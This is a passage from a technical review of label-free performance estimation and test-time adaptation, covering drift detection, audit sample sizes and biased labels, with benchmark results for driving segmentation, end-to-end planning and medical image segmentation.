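ATC still needs the relationship between confidence and error to stay the same. On the skin images, Li and colleagues found an average discrepancy of 8.3 points with ATC. Their own tool, MOVAL, reduced this to 3.9 points by adjusting confidence separately for each class and averaging several methods.

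A method can estimate accuracy well but give a poor estimate of precision, the share of "disease" labels that are right, which is more useful. The two worlds differ by only 4 points in accuracy but by 40 in precision. Across three classification tasks, Li and colleagues found that MOVAL's average error was 3.1 points for accuracy and 24.1 for precision. They advise checking precision estimates against a modest labelled sample when the disease is very rare or its frequency has changed.

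Radar researchers have tried a different assumption. *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* (Zang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) shows that average confidence tends to overestimate performance under shift because it ignores changes in how often the model predicts each class. The paper's method instead compares the model's output probabilities with the class proportions in the training data. Its estimates were more accurate than those of earlier methods on measured radar data. However, a real change in class proportions could look like a loss of accuracy, and the method would give the same estimate in both worlds above.

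Schirmer and colleagues make a weaker assumption than calibration. They need uncertainty to separate wrong predictions from right ones, and to do so about as well in use as in testing. For any uncertainty threshold,

error rate = uncertain − uncertain but right + confident but wrong

where each term is a share of all predictions. Only the first term is visible without labels. The paper assumes that, averaged over time, the share "uncertain but right" exceeds its level in testing by no more than the current share "confident but wrong". The error rate is then at least the share of uncertain predictions minus the share that was uncertain but right in testing. If these are 10% and 3%, the error rate is at least 7%.

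A minimum of this kind suits an alarm that must avoid false alerts, but it can miss confident errors. If "uncertain" means confidence below 0.8, none of the 1,000 predictions in the two worlds is uncertain. The method would give no minimum above zero in either world, even though half the "disease" labels in the second are wrong.

### Where the assumptions fail

In medicine, accuracy is easiest to estimate without labels when the change is a new scanner, since the disease and its definition stay the same. Li and colleagues designed MOVAL mainly for such changes. They advise users to check that specialists still label cases in the same way, that patients come from a similar population and, ideally, that each class is about as common as before. A hospital that opens a screening site may change the scanner, the population and the frequency of disease at once.

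Overlap is a particular problem in driving because no labelled collection contains every object in every kind of weather. Glare can also violate the covariate shift assumption. A car might be hidden behind a white patch of glare in 2% of cases on a quiet road and 20% in heavy traffic. Identical images from the two roads then have different chances of containing a car, so labels from the quiet road would lead to the wrong estimate of accuracy in heavy traffic.

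Even the cause of a shift can matter. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) simulates changes in the data of a model that predicts which customers will leave a music streaming service. In one simulation, customers became less active. In another, a software fault recorded zero activity for a random half of them. Both lowered the recorded activity, but only the first made customers more likely to leave.

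The researchers compared importance weighting with optimal transport, which matches new cases to old ones and keeps the old labels. The table gives the average error in the estimated F1 score, a measure from 0 to 1 that combines missed cases and false alarms.

| What changed | Assuming no change | Importance weighting | Optimal transport |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers' behaviour | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
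| The recording of their activity | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

When both changed, assuming that performance had not changed gave a better estimate than either method. The data were customer records, so the figures do not carry over to images, but hospitals face the same ambiguity. Grainier X-rays may mean that patients are heavier, which could change how common a disease is, or that somebody has lowered the exposure settings, which would not affect how common it is.

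Adaptation makes these assumptions even less likely to hold because the model changes along with the data. In *Towards Reliable Test-Time Adaptation*, Nam, Kim and colleagues (2025) used TENT to adapt a model to one unchanging kind of noise. The model became overconfident, and its calibration error tripled. *AETTA* (2024) shows a failed adaptation in which confidence rose while accuracy fell. Schirmer and colleagues reset their uncertainty threshold after each update by running the current model on the old labelled data. This accounts for changes in the model, but measures them only on old images.

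There is also evidence that adaptation can make accuracy easier to estimate. Some methods measure how often several models agree with one another on old and new data. Under many shifts, after a mathematical transformation, agreement on new data has a straight-line relation to agreement on old data, and accuracy follows the same line. Researchers can therefore fit the line to agreement and use it to predict accuracy. *Test-Time Adaptation Induces Stronger Accuracy and Agreement-on-the-Line* (2023) reports that adapting the models strengthens this relation. But the relation is an empirical pattern that a new shift could break. Agreement also could not distinguish the two worlds above, because any group of models would agree equally often in both.

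### Input drift and harm

Many monitoring tools check for drift, a difference between new inputs and old ones. *When to Trust a PFN* (2026) explains why drift is a poor guide to accuracy. The error rate is the probability of meeting a case that the model gets wrong, so drift changes it only if such cases become more or less common overall. Even a large shift among cases that the model gets right has no effect.

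The paper gives four examples, all using data in tables, such as hospital readmissions and credit records. Every drift detector tested could distinguish old data from new, scoring at least 0.9 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Yet accuracy fell by less than 4.84 percentage points, the paper's threshold for harm. That threshold is high, since a loss of four points could matter a great deal in a clinic.

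*Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, 2025) reports the same pattern in hospital records. A model for predicting death within 14 days lost little performance over several years from 2017, but detectors that measure the distance between old and new data raised many alarms.

Harm can also occur without input drift, as in a concept shift. *Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift* (2026) gives an example in which the inputs stay the same but some of the correct answers change at random. With two classes, if one in ten correct answers flips, a model's accuracy falls from 98% to 88.4%.

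Tracking drift can still be worthwhile. *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data* (Kore et al., 2024) tested drift detection on X-rays from the period when COVID-19 appeared and on artificial changes. It found that performance was a poor indicator of drift and that detecting drift depended heavily on the number of images. It recommends tracking drift where labels are too costly for real-time evaluation. A hospital could then collect labels when a drift alarm goes off, though not every alarm would justify this, because with enough images a statistical test will detect differences too small to matter.

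### What a few labels buy

Ten labels would usually be enough to distinguish the two worlds. If the hospital checks the diagnosis of ten patients chosen at random from the 100 labelled "disease", the chance that at least eight have the disease is about 94% in the first world and 5% in the second.

Estimating how often rare misses occur takes far more labels. *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence in the United Kingdom* (Nash, Vaz and colleagues, 2026) considers a service in which software reports normal X-rays without a radiologist, which UK rules do not currently allow. Hospitals could no longer check the software's reports against a radiologist's, so the paper suggests that radiologists read a random sample of the X-rays the software called normal.

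Suppose that 0.2% of these X-rays show a missed disease, and the hospital wants to know if the rate has doubled to 0.4%. The approximate number it must audit is

n = [z₁√(p₀(1 − p₀)) + z₂√(p₁(1 − p₁))]² / (p₁ − p₀)²

Here p₀ is 0.002 and p₁ is 0.004. Setting z₁ to 1.645 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, and setting z₂ to 0.842 gives an 80% chance of detecting the doubling. The result is

n = (0.0735 + 0.0531)² / 0.002² ≈ 4,000

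In 4,000 X-rays, the hospital would expect 8 misses at the lower rate and 16 at the higher one, and chance could easily move either count by three or four. Misses come in whole numbers, so an exact calculation gives an audit of about 4,500 X-rays.

Suppose a small hospital's software calls 5,000 X-rays normal each year. To audit 4,000 of them in a year, its radiologists would have to read 80% of the images that the software was meant to spare them from reading. If they read 10%, the audit would take eight years, and the scanner, the patients or the model would probably change in that time. A large failure is much easier to detect. If the rate of misses rises from 0.2% to 2%, about 150 X-rays are enough when the hospital raises the alarm at the second miss. Reading 10% of the images, radiologists would get through that many in less than four months.

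Hospitals could pool their audits, but pooling can hide where the problem is. If nine hospitals have a miss rate of 0.2% and a tenth has 2%, the average is 0.38%. This looks as if the miss rate has nearly doubled everywhere, although the model has failed at only one hospital.

Unlabelled cases can make an estimate based on a few labels more precise. In prediction-powered inference, an analyst averages the model's predictions over all cases and corrects this average using the errors found in a labelled sample. If the model predicts that 6% of 10,000 patients are ill, but its predictions in the sample are one percentage point too high on average, the corrected figure is 5%. *Generalized Prediction-Powered Inference, with Application to Binary Classifier Evaluation* (2026) shows that a further correction is necessary when the labelled cases differ from the rest. The method helps most when the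 predictions are informative. It would save little labelling in the audit of "normal" X-rays, because the model gives missed cases and healthy ones much the same score.

Rare classes further increase the number of cases that must be labelled. Han and colleagues give a formula for the fewest labels that can support a guarantee for each class. For two classes, it gives 42 labelled cases per class if the list of answers should include the correct one 90% of the time, with 95% confidence in the result. If 5 in every 1,000 women screened have breast cancer, a random sample would need about 8,400 women to include 42 with the disease.

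To measure how often a model misses a road hazard, a carmaker needs enough encounters with that hazard. Suppose a car meets a pedestrian in blinding low sun once every 10,000 km. To tell a 0.4% miss rate from 0.2%, the carmaker would need about 4,000 encounters, or 40 million km of driving. At 40 km per car per day, a test fleet of 100 cars would take 27 years to cover that distance, while 100,000 customers' cars would take ten days. But even with the larger fleet, the carmaker must still find the 4,000 encounters in its recordings. If it searches them with the same model, it will overlook the pedestrians that the model missed, so it needs another sensor, a different model or people to watch a random sample of them.

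An adapting model is also difficult to audit because labels collected over several months check the outputs of many versions of the model. The hospital can store the audited images and run the current version on them, but this measures its accuracy only under the conditions in which the images were taken.

### Labels that mislead

The calculations above assume that the labelled cases are a random sample and that the labels are correct, but in routine medical care often neither is true. If a model flags 80 of 100 patients with cancer and only flagged patients have a biopsy, every confirmed cancer is one that the model found, so its recorded detection rate is 100%. If doctors also biopsy a random 5% of the patients the model did not flag, they will find about one of the 20 missed cancers. Because only one in 20 unflagged patients has a biopsy, each cancer found this way counts as 20, which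 brings the estimate back to 80%. The correction is unreliable with so few cases, since finding none would give 100% and finding three would give 57%.

Delay also distorts the trend. If missed cancers take two years to surface on average, recent months will always have the fewest known misses, so the model will seem to be improving even if its miss rate is constant. The hospital can avoid this by comparing months only after all patients have had the same follow-up time, but the result then describes the model as it was years earlier.

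Radiologists' reports arrive sooner, but a radiologist who has seen the model's answer may be swayed by it. Nash and colleagues warn that false positives could bias human interpretation, and a reassuring "normal" could also lead a radiologist to overlook a cancer. Suppose a model detects 80 cancers and misses 20. If a radiologist reading independently finds 15 of the missed cancers, the model's recorded detection rate is 80 out of 95, or 84%. If the radiologist sees the model's answer first and finds only 5, the recorded rate rises to 80 out of 85, or 94%. Hospitals can reduce this bias by hiding the model's answer from the people who audit it. Retraining a model on reports influenced by its own answers may reinforce its mistakes.

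Errors that drivers prevent by taking over don't appear in the log as failures. Suppose a driving system would fail to brake in 10 of 1,000 approaches to a stopped car, and drivers take over in 8 of these and, out of caution, in 40 others. The log then shows 2 failures in 952 uninterrupted approaches, or 0.2%, although the true rate is 1%. Counting every takeover as a failure gives 5%. Engineers can replay the recordings to see whether the software had detected the stopped car, but after the driver brakes, the recordings show the driver's path, so engineers have to simulate the rest of the approach to find out whether the system would have braked in time.

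## Experiments on adapting models with driving data

Researchers can measure how adaptation affects a driving model by using recordings that people have labelled. They train a perception model, which recognises objects and road surfaces, on images from clear weather. They then run it on a stream of images from fog, night, rain and snow, and software adapts the model as the images arrive, without access to the labels. Afterwards, the researchers use the labels to score both the adapted model and the unadapted source model on the same images.

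### The datasets and the score

The most common test begins with Cityscapes, a collection of street scenes from European cities, and moves on to ACDC, which contains labelled road scenes in fog, at night, in rain and in snow. *Continual Test-Time Adaptation in Computer Vision* describes the usual version, in which the model goes through the four conditions in sequence without a reset. The SHIFT and CarlaTTA datasets consist of computer-generated scenes in which conditions change gradually, for example from day to night. CarlaTTA's images come from a driving simulator, but they are recorded in advance, so the model's outputs do not affect the images that follow.

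The model's task is semantic segmentation, which means giving every pixel a class such as "road", "car" or "person". The score for a class is its intersection over union:

IoU = correct pixels / (correct pixels + missed pixels + wrongly added pixels)

If 1,000 pixels show pedestrians and the model finds 800 of them but also labels 200 pixels of pavement as pedestrians, the IoU is 800 / 1,200, or 67%. The mIoU is the mean IoU over all classes.

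mIoU can rise even when a model gets much worse at recognising an important class. With 19 classes, as in Cityscapes, the pedestrian score could fall from 70% to 50% and the mIoU would still rise by 0.8 points if the other 18 classes gained two points each. The pedestrian score itself mostly reflects pedestrians close to the camera, because one ten times as far away covers about a hundredth as many pixels. A model that found every near pedestrian and missed an equal number at ten times the distance could still score 99%.

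### Results by weather

The survey collects results from earlier publications for adaptation from Cityscapes to ACDC. The figures are mIoU in percent over ten rounds of the four conditions. The Hybrid-TTA method selects how to update the model based on the incoming image.

| Method | Fog | Night | Rain | Snow | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source model | 69.2 | 40.3 | 59.8 | 57.5 | 56.7 |
| New normalisation statistics | 68.5 | 38.2 | 58.5 | 55.8 | 55.3 |
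| TENT | 67.8 | 37.5 | 57.2 | 54.2 | 54.2 |
| CoTTA | 71.5 | 42.8 | 62.5 | 60.2 | 59.3 |
| Hybrid-TTA | 74.2 | 45.5 | 66.0 | 63.2 | 62.2 |

TENT made the model worse in all four conditions. The survey attributes this to the network, SegFormer, which normalises each image separately and so lacks the batch statistics that TENT relies on. That explains why TENT did not help, but not why it lowered the score, since a method with nothing to adjust would leave the score unchanged. The figures come from several publications, so differences in set-up may account for part of the drop. Night was the hardest condition for every method, and the best adapted model did worse at night than the source model did in any other condition.

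Lai and colleagues tested their method GOLD on five CarlaTTA sequences, where the source model uses a different kind of network.

| Sequence | Source model | MEMO | TENT | CoTTA | GOLD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day to night | 58.4 | 61.0 | 61.5 | 61.4 | 61.8 |
| Clear to fog | 52.8 | 55.1 | 56.0 | 56.8 | 57.1 |
| Clear to rain | 71.8 | 71.6 | 70.9 | 70.7 | 71.0 |
| Mixed changes | 46.2 | 36.7 | 50.8 | 46.3 | 48.9 |
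| City to highway | 24.7 | 23.6 | 32.8 | 33.8 | 34.5 |

Here TENT helped in four of the five sequences. But in the clear-to-rain sequence, where the source model performed best, every adapted model scored slightly lower than the source model. TENT showed the same pattern on small photographs, where it lowered accuracy only in mild conditions. MEMO, which adapts to one image at a time, lost 9.5 points when several conditions changed together. In the highway sequence, where both the mix of objects and their appearance change, GOLD gained almost ten points, but its score of 34.5% was still poor.

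More severe weather can also turn a gain from adaptation into a loss. *Towards Continual Test-Time Adaptation of Vision-Language Models in Open-Vocabulary Semantic Segmentation* (2026) compared several methods on Cityscapes images with three densities of fog. The method that helped most in light fog raised mIoU from 27.5% to 31.4%, but it lowered mIoU from 27.0% to 26.5% in medium fog and from 25.7% to 21.9% in dense fog. A carmaker that chose a method by testing only in light fog would have picked one that made the model worse in dense fog.

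### Repeated loops

Tests that run a sequence only once or a few times can end before the damage appears. In *Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework for Test-Time Adaptation*, Sójka, Masana and colleagues (2026) ran CarlaTTA's day-to-night sequence 20 times in a row. CoTTA had beaten the source model by three points on a single pass in Lai and colleagues' test, but over the 20 passes it averaged 50.9%, 7.5 points below the source model. Its score declined over time, so the last passes were worse than this average.

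The researchers then froze the parameters of CoTTA's teacher at their source values, instead of letting them move slowly towards the student's, and used the student for the predictions. They left the rest of the method unchanged. The table shows mIoU over all 20 rounds at different learning rates. The source model scored 58.4%.

| Learning rate | CoTTA | CoTTA with a frozen teacher |
|---|---|---|
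| 100 times the default | 4.9 | 21.6 |
| 10 times the default | 33.9 | 54.3 |
| Default | 50.9 | 60.8 |
| A tenth of the default | 58.0 | 61.3 |
| A hundredth of the default | 61.5 | 61.7 |

Freezing the teacher helped at every learning rate tested, but the model still failed when the rate was far too high. Ordinary CoTTA did best when its parameters hardly changed, so most of its gain probably came from recomputed normalisation statistics rather than from learning. On image classification tests of ordinary length, freezing the teacher gave mixed results because the student sometimes adapted too slowly.

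Other studies of road scenes have also found a decline. In the vision-language study, TENT and a method called MLMP collapsed by the second or third pass over corrupted Cityscapes images and never recovered, even though the order of the corruptions varied. SVDP beats the source model by about four points in the survey's ten-round average, but *Instance-Aware Test-Time Segmentation for Continual Domain Shifts* (2025) reports that it lost 5% mIoU in fog by the final iteration of a long test. The method in *Dance Across Shifts* (2026) did not decline over three successive rounds of ACDC, scoring 61.7%, 61.8% and 62.1%, but three rounds are too few to expose a slow decline.

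### Pedestrians, cyclists and other small classes

The comparisons above average over all classes, so they cannot show whether adaptation made the model better or worse at finding pedestrians or cyclists. Adaptation may have made it worse at this, because these classes cover few pixels and *Balanced Prompt Adaptation against Entropy-Induced Collapse for Test-Time Binary Segmentation* (2026) reports that entropy minimisation can favour the dominant class in segmentation too. In a road scene, the dominant class would usually be road, buildings or sky.

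Detectors, which draw boxes around objects, have a related problem. *VLOD-TTA* (Belal, Medeiros and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a detector proposed 167 overlapping boxes around a real person, with a top score of 0.14, and 45 boxes for a dog that was not there, with a top score of 0.15. Both scores were too low for the detector to report anything until ordinary entropy minimisation raised them and produced a false detection of the dog. To prevent this, the paper's method gives more weight to large clusters of boxes that agree, and it restores the original parameters after every image so that mistakes cannot accumulate. However, a distant cyclist may get only a few boxes and so have little influence on the update.

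The same questions arise when a carmaker changes a lidar sensor, which measures distances with laser pulses. *No Adaptation Without Observation* (2026) adapted a segmentation model between two public collections recorded with different equipment. The gain was 9.3 points from nuScenes to KITTI but only 3.1 points in the other direction, so the result for one sensor change is a poor guide to the result for another. *FIND* (Li, Hu and Duan, 2026) adapted detectors, which draw boxes around objects, to KITTI and improved on earlier adaptation methods by an average of 3.2 points. An average over object types could again hide a loss for cyclists.

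### Adapting a model that also plans the path

An end-to-end driving model is a single network that turns sensor data into a planned path. Its earlier layers represent the surroundings and its later layers plan from that representation, so adapting the earlier layers changes the planner's input. The planner learned in training to respond to certain patterns of features. An update that makes the detections more confident can shift those features in a way that makes the plan worse, and measuring entropy does not reveal this.

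Fang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Coordinating Perception and Planning for Test-Time Adaptation in End-to-End Driving*, designed a method called P²-TTA to deal with this. It minimises

L = average perception entropy + λ‖p̂ − p‖²

Here p is the car's observed position now, and p̂ is the position that the model predicts for this moment when the software reruns it on the previous frame. If the model predicts that the car will have moved 5 metres and it has moved 4.4, the second term is 0.36. The weight λ is normally 1. For each frame, the software does the following:

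1. It proposes a small change to the scales and shifts in selected normalisation layers.
2. It limits each of these parameters to within 0.005 of a running average of its earlier values.
3. It recalculates the planning term and keeps the change only if that term has fallen.

The main tests used nuScenes, a set of recorded drives in Boston and Singapore, with strong artificial noise added to the images. Path error is the average distance between the planned path and the one the human driver took, up to three seconds ahead. The collision rate is the share of plans that would have hit something in the recorded scene. These results are for UniAD, one of the six models tested. All three adapted versions include steps 2 and 3.

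| Images and adaptation | Path error (m) | Collision rate |
|---|---|---|
| Clean, none | 0.94 | 0.29% |
| Noisy, none | 1.38 | 0.95% |
| Noisy, perception term only | 1.37 | 0.83% |
| Noisy, planning term only | 1.29 | 0.99% |
| Noisy, both terms | 1.25 | 0.72% |

With the planning term alone, the paths came closer to the human driver's but led to more collisions. This can happen because a 30-centimetre shift towards a parked car adds little to the path error, even if it causes a collision. Using both terms gave the best result on both measures, but the collision rate was still two and a half times the rate on clean images.

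Fang and colleagues summarise their results as recovery, the share of the damage from noise that adaptation undoes. Across the six models, P²-TTA's average recovery was 36.4% for path error and 30.0% for collisions. The path-error average depends heavily on one model, CoIRL-AD, which had a recovery of 94.8%, but noise had increased its error by only about two centimetres. The average for the other five models is 24.7%.

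In simulated fog, the average recovery was 57.6% for path error but 23.3% for collisions. Fog had done little damage to UniAD's performance, and adaptation reduced its path error by three centimetres. Another model, DiffusionDrive, recovered 80% of its path error in fog, while its collision rate stayed at 0.12%. In snow, which did more damage, the average recovery was 26.0% for path error and 19.9% for collisions. Results for some scenes got worse after adaptation, including one in which the path became smoother but moved further from the driver's.

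A test without artificial noise used a model trained only on the Boston drives. In one district of Singapore, adaptation cut the model's path error from 1.06 to 0.90 metres and its collision rate from 0.45% to 0.25%. In Boston, the model had a path error of 0.61 metres and a collision rate of 0.01%.

The planning term has a weakness that tests on recorded drives cannot reveal. In nuScenes a person was driving, so the observed position shows what a competent driver did and is in effect a label that arrives one frame late. The final score also compares the plan with that driver's path. If the model were controlling the car, the observed position would mostly show how closely the car had followed the model's own plan, so a bad plan that the car carried out accurately would give a planning term close to zero.

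The term also needs an accurate position. When Fang and colleagues added location errors of about 1 metre and heading errors of 2 degrees, along with blur, UniAD still recovered 57.5% of its lost path accuracy. With errors of 4 metres and 10 degrees, it recovered none of it.

### Recorded drives and simulated drives

An open-loop test runs the model on a recording, so the next image is the same whatever the model plans. In a closed-loop test, a simulator moves the car according to the plan and generates the next image from the car's new position. If the car drifts towards the kerb, the next image shows an unusual view of the road, which can lead to a worse plan and more drift.

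*Model-Based Policy Adaptation for Closed-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) found that UniAD's path error was much larger when its own plans moved the simulated car than on recorded data, and that the gap widened the further ahead it had to predict. NAVSIM, a popular benchmark, falls between these two kinds of test because it plays out the model's planned path, but other road users do not react to the car. *Lao Siji* (2026) reports that some models score close to human drivers on NAVSIM, but that these scores are only weakly related to how well a model drives in a closed loop.

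P²-TTA's gains on NAVSIM were small. With noisy images, DiffusionDrive's overall score for safety, comfort and progress fell from 88.0 to 78.1 out of 100, and adaptation raised it to 78.9. But each test allowed only one update, so the method had little chance to adapt.

The closed-loop test ran five driving models on ten simulated routes from the Bench2Drive benchmark. The driving score combines progress with penalties for infractions. Noise cut the average score from about 71 to 50, and adaptation raised it to 56. All five models improved with adaptation, so the method can help even when no human is steering. Of the 50 runs in each condition, 18 had a collision with clean images, 33 with noisy images and 28 after adaptation.

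These results are weak evidence about safety. When Fang and colleagues tried several configurations, they reported the one with the highest adapted driving score, which favours the method. The number of routes with a collision fell most for TransFuser++, from seven to four. Even if adaptation prevented three collisions and caused none, all three differences would favour the method by chance one time in eight. A model that completed all ten routes without a collision could still have a true collision rate of about one in four per route. To estimate crash risk on real roads, researchers would also need to know how often such bad images occur and how often a driver or an emergency braking system would step in.

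### Computing time and months of use

On data-centre processors, P²-TTA took an average of 19.9 milliseconds per frame to adapt, but 47.2 milliseconds when adapting UniAD. A camera running at 30 frames per second delivers an image every 33 milliseconds, so UniAD could not adapt on every image even on that hardware. A car's computer must also run the driving model, and its power is limited. Teacher-student methods such as CoTTA need about twice the memory because they keep two copies of the network.

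*GaPaTTA* (2026) avoids running the network several times on each image and takes less than half the processing time of earlier segmentation methods. Adapting less often, for example on every tenth image, could also save processing time, but the software would then respond more slowly when a car enters fog.

None of these experiments comes close to months of driving. P²-TTA returns to the source model at the end of each nuScenes scene, which lasts about 20 seconds, so its results don't measure drift over a whole journey. Most segmentation tests repeat the same images in the same order and contain only objects from classes the model was trained to recognise. A car driven for an hour a day, adapting on every frame at 30 frames per second, would make 108,000 updates a day. Adapting to 7.5 million photographs in batches of 64 takes a similar number of updates, about 117,000. On a stream of 7.5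 million corrupted photographs, Sójka and colleagues found that CoTTA's learning rule, without its other safeguards, averaged 1.6% accuracy, compared with 16.8% for the source model.

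## Experiments on adapting models with medical images

Medical researchers test adaptation much as driving researchers do, but with a new hospital or make of scanner instead of new weather. The model's task is usually to outline an organ or a tumour. Karani, Chaitanya and colleagues (2021), in *Test-Time Adaptable CNNs for Robust Medical Image Segmentation*, gave examples in which a model scored at least 0.80 on images like those in its training data, 0.60 on images from a different scanner and 0.10 on images taken with a different protocol.

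### The Dice score

Most of these studies report the Dice score, which measures how far the model's outline overlaps with a specialist's:

Dice = 2 × correct / (2 × correct + missed + wrongly added)

The quantities are numbers of pixels, or of voxels in three-dimensional images. If a tumour fills 1,000 voxels and the model marks 800 of them plus 200 voxels of healthy tissue, the Dice score is 1,600 / 2,000, or 0.80. The IoU used for road scenes would be 0.67 for the same outline.

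The same boundary error lowers the Dice score more for a small object than for a large one. An outline that runs 1 mm inside the true edge all the way round scores 0.95 for a ball 6 cm across but 0.84 for one 2 cm across. A score of 0.85 may therefore be poor for a liver but good for a small tumour.

Some studies also report precision, the share of the marked area that is correct, and HD95, a distance between the two outlines. About 95% of the points on each outline lie within this distance of the other, so a stray patch far from the organ can raise HD95 a lot while barely changing the Dice score.

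### Twenty methods on seven kinds of image

Yu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *A Large Scale Benchmark for Test Time Adaptation Methods*, compared twenty methods under one protocol, MedSeg-TTA. They used a U-Net network throughout and one pair of datasets for each kind of image. For brain tumours, they trained on 1,350 MRI cases and tested on 60 from sub-Saharan Africa. For lungs, they trained on 662 X-rays from Shenzhen and tested on 138 from the United States.

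The table gives Dice scores. The last column counts the methods, out of twenty, that scored higher than the unadapted model.

| Images | Training site | New site, unadapted | New site, TENT | New site, best method | Methods that helped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CT, liver | 0.895 | 0.660 | 0.692 | 0.850 | 20 |
| Ultrasound, thyroid nodules | 0.722 | 0.481 | 0.555 | 0.833 | 19 |
| MRI, brain tumours | 0.705 | 0.595 | 0.648 | 0.668 | 18 |
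| Chest X-rays, lungs | 0.956 | 0.909 | 0.933 | 0.966 | 18 |
| Retinal photographs | 0.955 | 0.895 | 0.902 | 0.932 | 16 |
| Skin photographs, melanoma | 0.928 | 0.853 | 0.856 | 0.926 | 9 |
| Tissue slides, bowel cancer | 0.836 | 0.803 | 0.789 | 0.871 | 6 |

These counts come from the paper's detailed results, which differ from its text. The text gives 15 for retinal photographs and 17 for chest X-rays. It also gives 13 as the number of methods that did worse on tissue slides, but the detailed results show 14.

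Adaptation helped most reliably where the unadapted model had lost the most accuracy. On CT, ultrasound and MRI, accuracy fell by 11 to 24 points at a new site, and nearly every method recovered some of the loss. On tissue slides it fell by only 3 points, so the methods could recover little but could lower accuracy much further. The pattern is only approximate, since accuracy on chest X-rays fell by just 5 points and 18 methods still helped.

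A method's results on some kinds of image were a poor predictor of its results on others. SmaRT, which several of the same researchers developed, came second on five of the seven kinds of image and last on tissue slides.

### Why the best method changes

Each method assumes something about how the two sites differ. SFDA-FSM, the best method on five kinds of image, assumes that their images differ mainly in appearance. It replaces the low-frequency part of the image signal, which carries broad differences in brightness and contrast, and leaves the edges in place. This suits images from two X-ray machines that record the same lungs with different contrast.

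Other methods assume that organs keep a typical size or shape. This can help with lungs, but the glands on tissue slides vary in form, and laboratories also differ in their stains, scanners and magnification. Most methods using such prior knowledge lowered the Dice score on these slides. Yu and colleagues attribute wrong pseudo-labels on skin photographs to hair, glare and faint lesions.

In brain MRI, the assumption can hold for one part of a tumour and fail for another. The tumour core has strong contrast, while the swelling around it fades into healthy tissue. Methods that reward confidence tend to concentrate on the core and pull the outer edge inwards. Eighteen methods raised the average score across the three tumour regions, but fourteen lowered the score for the whole tumour, which includes the swelling.

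The CT results also depended on the measure. TENT raised the Dice score for the liver from 0.660 to 0.692, but precision fell from 0.88 to 0.75 and HD95 rose from 13.9 to 23.1. The model found slightly more of the liver but wrongly marked much more tissue as liver.

These explanations are plausible, but MedSeg-TTA can't confirm them because it used only one pair of datasets for each kind of image. Tissue slides may be hard to adapt to in general, or this pair may have been unusual. The ultrasound result also needs an independent repeat, because SFDA-FSM started 24 points below the score at the training site and finished 11 points above it. That could happen if the new images were easier to outline, but it is still surprising.

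SFDA-FSM also may not count as test-time adaptation. *A3-TTA* (Wu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) classes it with methods that train on a collected set of new images over several passes. In a hospital, that would be closer to a periodic update.

### Three makes of heart scanner

In *When Online Adaptation Hurts*, Huang (2026) trained a model to outline parts of the heart on MRI scans from Siemens machines. The model then processed scans from Philips, GE and Canon machines, in that order, without a reset. "New statistics" means recomputing only the normalisation statistics.

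| Method | Philips | GE | Canon | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unadapted | 0.791 | 0.751 | 0.727 | 0.768 |
| SAR | 0.733 | 0.742 | 0.761 | 0.742 |
| EATA | 0.734 | 0.742 | 0.757 | 0.741 |
| TENT | 0.732 | 0.742 | 0.761 | 0.741 |
| CoTTA | 0.788 | 0.716 | 0.640 | 0.739 |
| New statistics | 0.676 | 0.677 | 0.668 | 0.674 |
| Frozen model, 28 views | 0.803 | 0.758 | 0.740 | 0.779 |

All five adaptation methods had lower average scores across three heart structures than the unadapted model, but SAR, EATA and TENT beat it by about three points on Canon scans. Weighting each make of scanner equally reduces the unadapted model's lead over SAR from 2.6 points to 1.1.

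CoTTA lost 0.4 points on the Philips scans, 3.5 on GE and 8.7 on Canon. The feedback loop seems to have caused these increasing losses, though CoTTA may be poorly suited to Canon scans. Testing the scanner makes in a different order would help to distinguish between these explanations.

Huang's own method keeps the model's parameters fixed, so one patient's scan cannot affect the next patient's result. It resizes each image to seven scales and flips it in four ways, which gives 28 versions. The model outlines every version, then the software maps the results back to the original position and averages the probabilities. The method has to run the network 28 times for each image.

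The gain was only about one point, and Huang chose 28 views by comparing scores on the same three makes, which favours the method. Averaging over flips alone lowered the Canon score from 0.727 to 0.725, which contradicts the paper's claim that averaging can never do worse than the unadapted model.

Huang also tried several ways of tidying the averaged outlines, but none raised the average score. Keeping only the largest connected region can delete a real part that is separate from it, and smoothing between neighbouring slices can erase an abrupt change in the anatomy.

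The author describes the paper as a draft. It reports no repeated runs, patient numbers or adaptation settings, so on its own it is weak evidence that adaptation harms heart models.

### Other studies of the same scans

Two other studies used the same heart dataset. In *MedAdaptAgent*, Gu, Liu and colleagues (2026) also found that adaptation lowered the score after a change of scanner make, from 0.773 to 0.746 with TENT and to about 0.5 with SAR and EATA. Each result again came from a single run.

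Wu and colleagues found the opposite. All nine existing methods they tested raised the average from 0.697 to between 0.699 and 0.758, and their own method raised it to 0.801. Their unadapted model was weaker than Huang's, which may explain much of the disagreement.

| Scanner | Huang, unadapted | Huang, TENT | Wu, unadapted | Wu, TENT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Philips | 0.791 | 0.732 | 0.717 | 0.765 |
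| GE | 0.751 | 0.742 | 0.644 | 0.740 |
| Canon | 0.727 | 0.761 | 0.726 | 0.749 |

In both studies, models adapted with TENT ended up between 0.73 and 0.77, which was an improvement if they started at 0.64 but a loss if they started at 0.79. On Canon scans, the two unadapted models were equally good, and TENT helped both. This suggests that the different starting scores explain the different results, but it doesn't prove it, because the studies also differed in other ways. For example, Wu and colleagues adapted to each scanner make separately.

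*VISTA* (Deng, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) provides a firmer check on brain tumours, using African scans from the same collection as MedSeg-TTA and repeating every experiment three times. Its unadapted model scored 0.784, compared with 0.595 in MedSeg-TTA. TENT went from a 5-point gain in MedSeg-TTA to a 0.6-point loss in *VISTA*, and SmaRT went from a 7-point gain to a 6-point loss. On scans of children's tumours, repeat runs of several methods varied by about 0.7 to 1.8 points, so TENT's loss could be chance, but SmaRT's probably was not.

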